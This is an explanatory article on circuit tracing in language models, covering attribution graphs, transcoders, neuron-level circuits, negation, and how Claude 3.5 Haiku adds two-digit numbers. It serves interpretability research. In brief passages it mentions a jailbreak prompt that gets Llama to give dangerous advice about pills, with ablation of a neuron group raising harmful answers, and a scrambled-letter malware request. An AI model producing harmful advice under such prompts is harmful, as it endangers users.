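# How Language Models Process Negation and Arithmetic, and Whether They Have an Internal Monologue: The Evidence from Circuit Tracing

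## What it means to trace a circuit in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but they do not write the steps the trained model follows to get from a question to an answer. Those steps are implicit in billions of numerical weights, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover them. Much of its work is tracing circuits, which means finding out which internal parts of a model produce a given answer and how those parts pass information to one another.

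Researchers have used circuit tracing to study how language models understand the word "not" and do arithmetic. Since July 2026, similar evidence has also been part of a dispute over whether some models have a rudimentary internal monologue before they answer.

### One prompt, one forward pass

A capable model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, works through this example in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

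The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It converts each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. The intermediate layers add more information.

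Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, never the reverse. The MLP uses many simple units called neurons to transform the vector at each position independently of the others.

In the Jordan prompt, an attention head in an early layer copies the fact that the previous token is "Michael" onto the position of "Jordan". Neither name alone identifies the basketball player, but the residual stream at "Jordan" now holds both. MLPs at that position respond to the combination by adding what the model has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago. They add whatever might be useful, because later tokens cannot influence an earlier position and nothing at "Jordan" indicates that the next word should be a sport. In later layers, attention heads at the last token, "of", fetch the relevant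 item from the "Jordan" position. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. "Basketball" scores highest. This whole process is one forward pass, and to write a longer text the model appends the new token and runs another.

This account of factual recall rests on experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which reports that MLPs in the lower layers add attributes of the subject at its position, and that attention then extracts the right one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-based models but finds that attention contributes more in Qwen-based models. A mechanism found in one family of models therefore can't be assumed to exist in another without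 testing.

Because every part only adds to the residual stream, the vector at the last position after all $L$ layers is a plain sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i)$$

Here $E$ is the starting vector of the token, $A_i$ is what the attention heads of layer $i$ added, and $M_i$ is what its MLP added. A normalisation step comes before the logits, but if we hold its scale fixed, the rest is linear, so each logit is also a sum of contributions from individual parts. Researchers mostly look at the difference between the logits of two candidate answers $a$ and $b$. This logit difference, $\ell(a) - \ell(b)$, equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 2 means $a$ is about 7.4 times as likely as $b$. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, base their study of the word "not" on these two quantities.

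The sum at "of" leaves out the head that copied "Michael", because that head wrote to the residual stream at "Jordan". The head affects the answer only through the MLPs and heads that later read its output. Ranking parts by their direct contribution to the logits would miss it, so researchers also need to follow the connections between parts.

### Circuits, and two senses of tracing them

A circuit is a set of components or features whose interactions produce a particular behaviour. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activity that responds to a recognisable concept or property. For the Jordan prompt, the circuit would include the head that copies "Michael", the MLPs that look up the player and the heads that retrieve the sport.

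*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a graph of components and connections, and formally defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of it. The circuit is a faithful explanation of a task if the model still performs the task after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. A faithful circuit could still leave out a second route to the same answer, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists completeness, meaning that the circuit should capture all the pathways the model uses for the task.

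The best-known manual example is a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to a network of 26 attention heads, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the routine that such work follows. Researchers pick a behaviour the model is good at and decide how finely to divide the model (into whole layers, say, or single heads). They intervene on the parts to see which ones matter, guess what each of those does, test the guess, and repeat until a small, stable set remains. This is slow and depends on the researchers' choices about what to test, so others have written algorithms that prune the graph automatically.

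In 2020, the word "circuit" meant a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Since then, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes, researchers have applied it to any collection of network components and some of their connections.

"Circuit tracing" now has a narrow and a wide sense too. In the narrow sense, it means making attribution graphs, a method published in March 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt that shows which features influenced which others, and by how much, on the way to the answer. Researchers compute it on a more interpretable stand-in for the model, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model itself. In the wide sense, it covers any study that locates the components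 behind a behaviour, whatever the tool, including the work that identified the 26 attention heads.

Most of the detailed work on negation traces circuits in the broad sense. Zhou and colleagues did their closest analysis on the open-weight models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off and patched attention in chosen layers, using 648 prompt pairs made from 162 questions in four templates. They did not build attribution graphs.

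An attribution graph can describe in detail how a model processes a single prompt, but little of that description may apply to the next one. A study over a dataset gives a result that holds on average, but researchers usually assume that the model uses the same mechanism for every example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* objects that the standard workflow has no step to check this assumption. A model might well use different mechanisms to process "not a gas" and "not in Asia", and an average over both could fail to describe either mechanism.

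### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal vectors to predict a chosen property, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Both methods can show that the vectors contain some information, but not that the model uses it when it answers. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe may recover information that the model never uses.

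In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear partway through the layers in the Jacobian lens, a readout that lists the words an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce. The "spider" pattern could be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced it with an "ant" pattern, and the answer changed to "6". Later layers had used the pattern to determine the number of legs.

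Researchers use several interventions like this swap. In ablation, they switch off a component or a direction and measure what the model loses. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream to see whether the output changes as the direction's label predicts. In patching, they use a pair of prompts and copy internal activity from one run into the other. For the Jordan example, the second prompt might be "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". The researcher runs both prompts, stores one component's activity from each, inserts the stored activity from one run into the other, and checks how the logit difference between "basketball" and "golf" changes. Putting Woods activity into the Jordan run tests whether the answer depends on that component, while putting Jordan activity into the Woods run tests whether the component is enough to bring "basketball" back.

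Interventions can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues note that patching may flip an answer either by removing information the model needed or by adding information that favours the other answer. Ablation avoids this ambiguity because it adds nothing from another prompt. However, blocking attention between two positions at one layer does not remove information that passed between them at earlier layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the information.

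Nanda also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms. The ant experiment identifies a variable, the animal, and shows that later layers use it. It doesn't show how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider", or what operation it used to get from "spider" to "8". For negation and arithmetic, researchers most want to identify that operation.

### Why "not" and sums make good test cases

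Much factual recall is close to simple addition. Zhou and colleagues give the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Colosseum" promotes things connected with the Colosseum, "country" promotes countries, and the model answers "Italy" because both words independently promote it. Addition doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" can attach to any concept, so it doesn't promote any particular answer, and "amphibian" by itself promotes answers like "frog". Negation therefore requires a kind of composition that the Colosseum prompt doesn't, because the model has to combine the two words into something neither supplies alone.

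Negation also suits the available methods. A sentence with "not" and the same sentence without it differ by one word but call for different answers, so they can be used as a pair for patching.

Arithmetic has other advantages. Every sum has one exact answer, so an experimenter can change a digit and know beforehand how the answer and each intermediate value should change. Memorization is also easier to rule out for arithmetic than for facts. A model may have stored that Michael Jordan played basketball, but there are more than eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model that adds such pairs reliably must be computing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) accordingly includes addition among the six tasks on which it compares circuits across models. Longer expressions allow a further test, such as Nanda's example of (3 + 4) × 2, where the natural procedure passes through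 7, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers find 7 inside the model, and altering it changes the answer to match, they have found an intermediate step in the model's calculation.

Many models split numbers into single digits, so a value such as 22 has no token of its own. A readout limited to single tokens can therefore miss a quantity that the model represents.

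### Four things "internal monologue" could mean

The most obvious candidate for an internal monologue is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before a final answer. Like an ordinary monologue, it consists of sentences in order, and anyone with access to the text can read it. Each token the model writes also becomes input to the next forward pass, so a calculation can continue for longer than the fixed number of layers would allow in a single pass.

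A silent intermediate step is a concept or value, such as the spider, that the model computes and uses to reach an answer without writing it. When Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as reasoning "in its head", they mean that it takes such steps within the forward pass rather than out loud. A single step hardly amounts to a monologue, since a pocket calculator also carries digits internally and nobody credits it with inner speech.

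In the more ambitious sense, an internal monologue is a series of word-like states that the model can report and use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude models have a small, changing set of what they call "unspoken words". Their evidence suggests that the model can name these concepts when asked, can hold one in mind on instruction while copying out an unrelated sentence, and relies on them for reasoning in several steps. Internal use alone is not enough, because a model can use a quantity that is not available for report. For example, models count the characters in a line of text to help predict where the line will break, but Dehaene and Naccache observe in their commentary that this count stays outside the reportable states unless the task calls for it.

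Finally, "internal monologue" could mean inner speech that the model experiences, as people experience theirs. Philosophers call subjective experience phenomenal consciousness and distinguish it from access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and Anthropic states that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences.

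The dispute is mainly about the word-like states. Nobody doubts that chains of thought exist, interventions have revealed silent steps in several models, and the experiments do not settle whether models have experiences. The press reported the claim about unspoken words as a monologue, as in The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) distinguished the finding from the chain of thought that users see, but linked it to the debate over machine consciousness.

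Specialists who accept most of the data still disagree about how much structure it reveals. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, find strong support for a set of reportable representations. They are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms govern what enters and let earlier states shape later ones. Gurnee and colleagues concede a related limit: a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that three concepts are active, but not how the model binds them together, which is the least a monologue would require.

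## How an attribution graph is built and how far it can be trusted

An attribution graph for a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can contain hundreds of features, with a number on each connection between them. Computing those numbers requires several approximations, each of which limits what the graph can show.

### Replacing neurons with features

Individual neurons are hard to use as the units of a circuit because many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with transcoders, which are wider substitutes for MLP layers. A transcoder is trained to produce the same output as the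 original layer from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

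$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what an active feature adds at each layer. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps most features inactive.

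The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and an error of about 11.5%.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder's reconstructions for every MLP and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. The two models agreed on the most likely token 50% of the time. Errors in early layers feed into later ones and compound. A model that disagrees with the original this often is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, so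 the method adds a correction for each prompt.

### Making the stand-in exact for one prompt

The researchers run the original model on the prompt they want to explain and record its internal activity. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The researchers also freeze the normalisation denominators and the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from each earlier one.

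The corrected version, called the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. It matches because the researchers added back whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it further away.

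Freezing also makes the connections between features linear. A feature's output travels along the residual stream and through attention heads that copy it with fixed strength. Its contributions to a later feature add to those of other features before the later feature's threshold is applied.

### What an edge measures

Each edge in the graph runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$ and has the value

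$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective weight from source to target. The weight is the amount by which one unit of source activation changes the target's input, summed over all the direct routes between them. The edges into a target add up to its pre-activation, which is its total input before the threshold applies:

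$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

As an invented example, take a "basketball" feature at the word "of", with a threshold of 1.0 and three inputs.

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" feature | 4.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| "Other sports" feature | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Error node | | | +0.3 |
| **Pre-activation of "basketball"** | | | **+1.5** |

The total of 1.5 is above the threshold, so the feature is active at 1.5. From these numbers, we can also predict that halving the "Michael Jordan" feature would reduce its edge to 1.0 and the total to 0.5, which would switch "basketball" off. We can't make a similar prediction for the error node, which stands for whatever the transcoder failed to capture and so can't be labeled. It also has no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced it.

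Many effects pass through several features in turn. To measure them, the method takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for its target. In the example, the error node's share is 0.3 out of 3.1, or about 10%. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

with each power of $N$ covering paths one step longer than the last.

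### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. The default pruning setting typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one acronym prompt, it left 55 nodes, while a looser setting left 236.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person has to make it readable. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. They then group features with the same role into a supernode. For example, one test prompt asks the model to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the abbreviation, so researchers group the three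 into one supernode.

Grouping features into labelled supernodes involves a lot of judgement. For example, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A supernode labelled "say during" could therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to the next.

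The finished diagram for the Jordan prompt has two main routes. "Plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general. The "Michael Jordan" features activate basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". The researchers tested this by suppressing supernodes in the original model. Suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other supernode, as expected from the diagram's two parallel routes.

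However, the method guarantees some of the agreement in these tests. The researchers suppress a feature over a range of layers, hold activity in that range at the altered values and freeze attention patterns, so direct effects within the range must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and give more weight to changes in the model's output. They also fix their labels and groups before measuring anything. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, so the sizes of their reported effects are close to a best case.

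### How much of the computation a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically by ablating features and comparing the effects with the influence values. The rank correlation across pairs of features was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew with each further layer, so a short link in a graph has better support than a long chain.

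Much of the influence on an answer can come from error nodes. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence led back to the words of the prompt and 39% began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% led back to the prompt. Error nodes make up a much larger share when the text is unusual. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

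Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies are successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours.

Another problem is that cross-layer features can skip layers, which makes graphs simpler but may remove silent intermediate steps that the model really takes. For an analogy prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, the average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at the first layer. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen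 and Denmark features also reinforced each other, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that a transcoder can misrepresent how a model computes its output. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary, but a model may have taken an intermediate step even if its cross-layer graph shows none.

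### What the graphs leave out about attention

Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Models complete it with "Sally" using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Haiku's graph for such a prompt connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is how the model matched the two "Aunts".

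The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these features affect the answer, but how they direct attention is still conjecture.

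By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter to the explanation. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those "can't answer" features. To see this, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and include features that were active in only one of the two.

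Both omissions could matter for negation. If "not" changes where a model attends, or works by keeping some feature inactive, an ordinary attribution graph could show the model reaching the right answer without showing how "not" affected it.

### A test on a known mechanism

Other groups have rebuilt the method. Neuronpedia, an online reference for the internals of neural networks, lists libraries from participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and from the research group EleutherAI. It reports that replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing.

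The interpretability company Goodfire tried a harder test, on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other means. GPT-2 Small, an older open model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two digits larger than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59% token accuracy, and traced that one prompt. It then measured how the most influential features affected each possible end year for about a hundred starting years.

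The graph led to relevant features. Most of the activity ran from the "11" to the final position. The strongest feature for the answer "18" was active on later dates in ordinary text, including one in Roman numerals. This feature suppressed end years up to about 12 and promoted later ones, as the prompt requires.

The features only partly matched the known neurons, though. The end year at which those neurons switch from suppressing to promoting depends on the starting year. The strongest transcoder feature lacked this dependence and promoted 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted end years from just above 10 to about 30. Goodfire had hand-picked these features as especially clear or interesting. Goodfire suggests that measuring one feature in isolation may explain some of the difference, but leaves the cause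 open. The transcoder may also divide the comparison among many narrow features where GPT-2 uses a few broad neurons. In that case, the graph would be right about the function GPT-2 computes but wrong about how the model divides up the computation.

### Circuits of plain neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with a baseline that used the model's own neurons, setting all neurons below a chosen activation level to zero. Transcoders did substantially better on the study's measures of interpretability and reconstruction, though tracing neurons would be safer if transcoders can alter the mechanism they are supposed to reveal.

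Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, obtained a more favourable result by selecting neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. They used subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". For each set of sentences they ranked the neurons, kept the top ones and replaced the activity of the rest with its average. They measured

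$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole preference for the right verb.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, which learn features that reconstruct a vector. The comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders, and a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. But neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction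 error, so the graph has no error nodes, which represent what learned features fail to reconstruct.

### Automatic labels and groups

In April 2026, the same team published *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a way to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. The method describes each neuron by the prompt words that drive it and the possible answers it promotes. An algorithm then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. Researchers still choose the number of groups.

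For eight groups that people had already assembled, the model's descriptions predicted responses to input words about as well as an expert's did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). They predicted effects on the output better than the expert's did (0.81 against 0.65), although the system could pick the best of 20 candidate descriptions. ADAG also found a group that mattered for a known jailbreak prompt that gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching the group off raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%.

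Patel and colleagues took a simpler approach in August 2026. They gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group the features. Their main test used 100 questions about capitals in which the model first has to work out a state or country, like the Dallas question that Lindsey and colleagues had traced by hand. The system recovered a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. It missed the step in two others, and the last pruned graph contained no features for it.

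GPT-5 mini's input included the question and the model's likely answers, which gave strong hints about what to look for. The interventions are stronger evidence, because suppressing the recovered supernodes made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely. Labelling a graph this way costs between a few cents and about 60 cents. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers had already found, probably because the exact numbers a feature responds to matter more there than its general topic.

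### Whether neurons need replacing at all

The case for learned features rests on the idea that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata separates each neuron's positive activations from its negative ones and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In Cammarata's view, the mixing that looked arbitrary mostly comes from a neuron's original job spreading to related cases. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

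A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using automatically written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

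Anthropic researchers reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, though its inputs alone seem to suggest two unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Their companion post reports that steering models with neurons works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

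The main objection so far is the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The circuits of 200 neurons are consistent with this result because they only have to preserve a choice between two verb forms. But even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a full account of one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of them.

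Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If this is right, methods that read concepts from the residual stream would still have to separate overlapping signals.

Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata and Anthropic's researchers think, some findings from the existing graphs will hold. Where researchers changed the original model and its answer changed as predicted, that result is valid whatever units they used to find it. But the route a graph shows from prompt to answer becomes less certain, including the number of steps and how the work divides among features, because a transcoder can change both. Researchers can check these by tracing the same prompts again with neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for the capitals question in Llama and again found small groups of neurons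 for the intermediate state. Their method also freezes attention patterns, so retracing with it would not explain attention.

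## Attribution graphs of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers usually label a feature in an attribution graph by guessing what it responds to from samples of text. They can avoid most of this guesswork with small sums, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They can run the model on every pair and record exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced one sum, 36 + 59, in detail. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues found some of the same features active in text that contained no written sum.

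The full prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the prefix, but the researchers included it to compare Haiku with Anthropic's smaller 18-layer research model, which adds much better with it. Haiku got all the two-digit sums right, and the 18-layer model got 98.6%. The two models have similar families of addition features, though the 18-layer model's are less precise.

### How to read an operand plot

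An operand plot shows how active a feature is at the "=" sign for each pair of operands, the two numbers being added. The plot is a 100-by-100 grid, with the first operand along one axis and the second along the other.

A feature that depends on only one operand is equally active along a whole row or column, so it produces a stripe. Pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal, so a feature that tracks the sum produces diagonal lines or bands. Patterns that depend on last digits repeat every ten squares. In the table below, an underscore stands for any digit, so _9 means a number ending in 9.

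| What the feature responds to | Pattern on the grid | Example from 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one operand | One broad stripe | Add something near 57 |
| Last digit of one operand | Thin stripes, ten apart | Add _9 |
| Sizes of both operands | One patch | Near 36 plus near 60 |
| Last digits of both operands | Separate points, ten apart in each direction | _6 + _9 |
| Size of the sum | One diagonal band | Sum near 92 |
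| Last digit of the sum | Thin diagonals, ten apart | Sum ends in 5 |

For these 10,000 prompts, the plot completely describes the feature's activity at the "=" sign. It also exposed mistakes in the researchers' labels. From ordinary text alone, they had mistaken the _6 + _9 feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tends to come next in both cases. The grid distinguishes them, since the _6 + _9 feature appears as a set of points and a feature for any sum ending in 5 appears as a set of diagonals. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate size at different precisions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such errors must be worse for features such as those about refusing a request, where no grid of all possible inputs exists.

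### The route from 36 and 59 to 95

The graph begins with features on the two operands. Some respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its approximate size. Attention carries this information to the "=" sign. There, "add" features respond to one operand, "lookup table" features to a combination of both, and "sum" features to the total.

One path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 activate an "add _9" feature. This feeds the lookup table feature _6 + _9, which activates "sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the sum. The "add something near 57" feature feeds a lookup table feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which activates "sum near 92". Ameisen and colleagues also show a third path with precision between these two.

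Finding the sum takes both the last digit and the estimate. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 all end in 5, but only 95 is close to 92. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the estimate can be a few units off, as it is here, and still select the right one. If it were much further off, we would expect the answer to be off by 10. In the last layers, a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95 combines with the others to raise the logit for "95", which Haiku writes as a single token.

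Students usually learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The diagram has no separate step for carrying, although Haiku describes one when asked how it got the answer. Haiku doesn't need that step because its estimate already takes both numbers into account in full.

### Why the model needs lookup table features

It may seem wasteful to have a feature for _6 + _9 when the model could detect "sum ends in 5" directly. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single step can't do this. If a feature's inputs come straight from the two operands $a$ and $b$, the total that has to exceed its threshold has the form

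$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u$ is the first operand's contribution, $v$ the second's, and $c$ a constant. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, and the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, which are not 5.

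A lookup table feature avoids the problem because it only has to detect one pair of final digits, such as a 6 at the end of one number and a 9 at the end of the other. It can do this with a threshold high enough to require both contributions. A later feature for "sum ends in 5" can then combine the outputs of several lookup table features, such as _6 + _9 and _7 + _8. In effect, Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, and uses it as one step in a longer calculation.

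The proof applies to transcoder features and, according to Ameisen and colleagues, to Haiku's own neurons, but it doesn't apply to every language model. Neurons in Llama and several other open families multiply two totals, and a product can pick out a particular sum in one step. For example, $(s-4)(6-s)$ is positive for only one whole number, $s = 5$. Those models therefore may not use the same lookup step.

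### Changing the features and watching the answer

The researchers tested the diagram by setting each group of features to the negative of its original activity. Suppressing the last-digit features on either operand also suppressed the features for _6 + _9, sums ending in 5 and sums ending in 95, but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the operands' approximate sizes weakened the size estimate without affecting the last-digit path.

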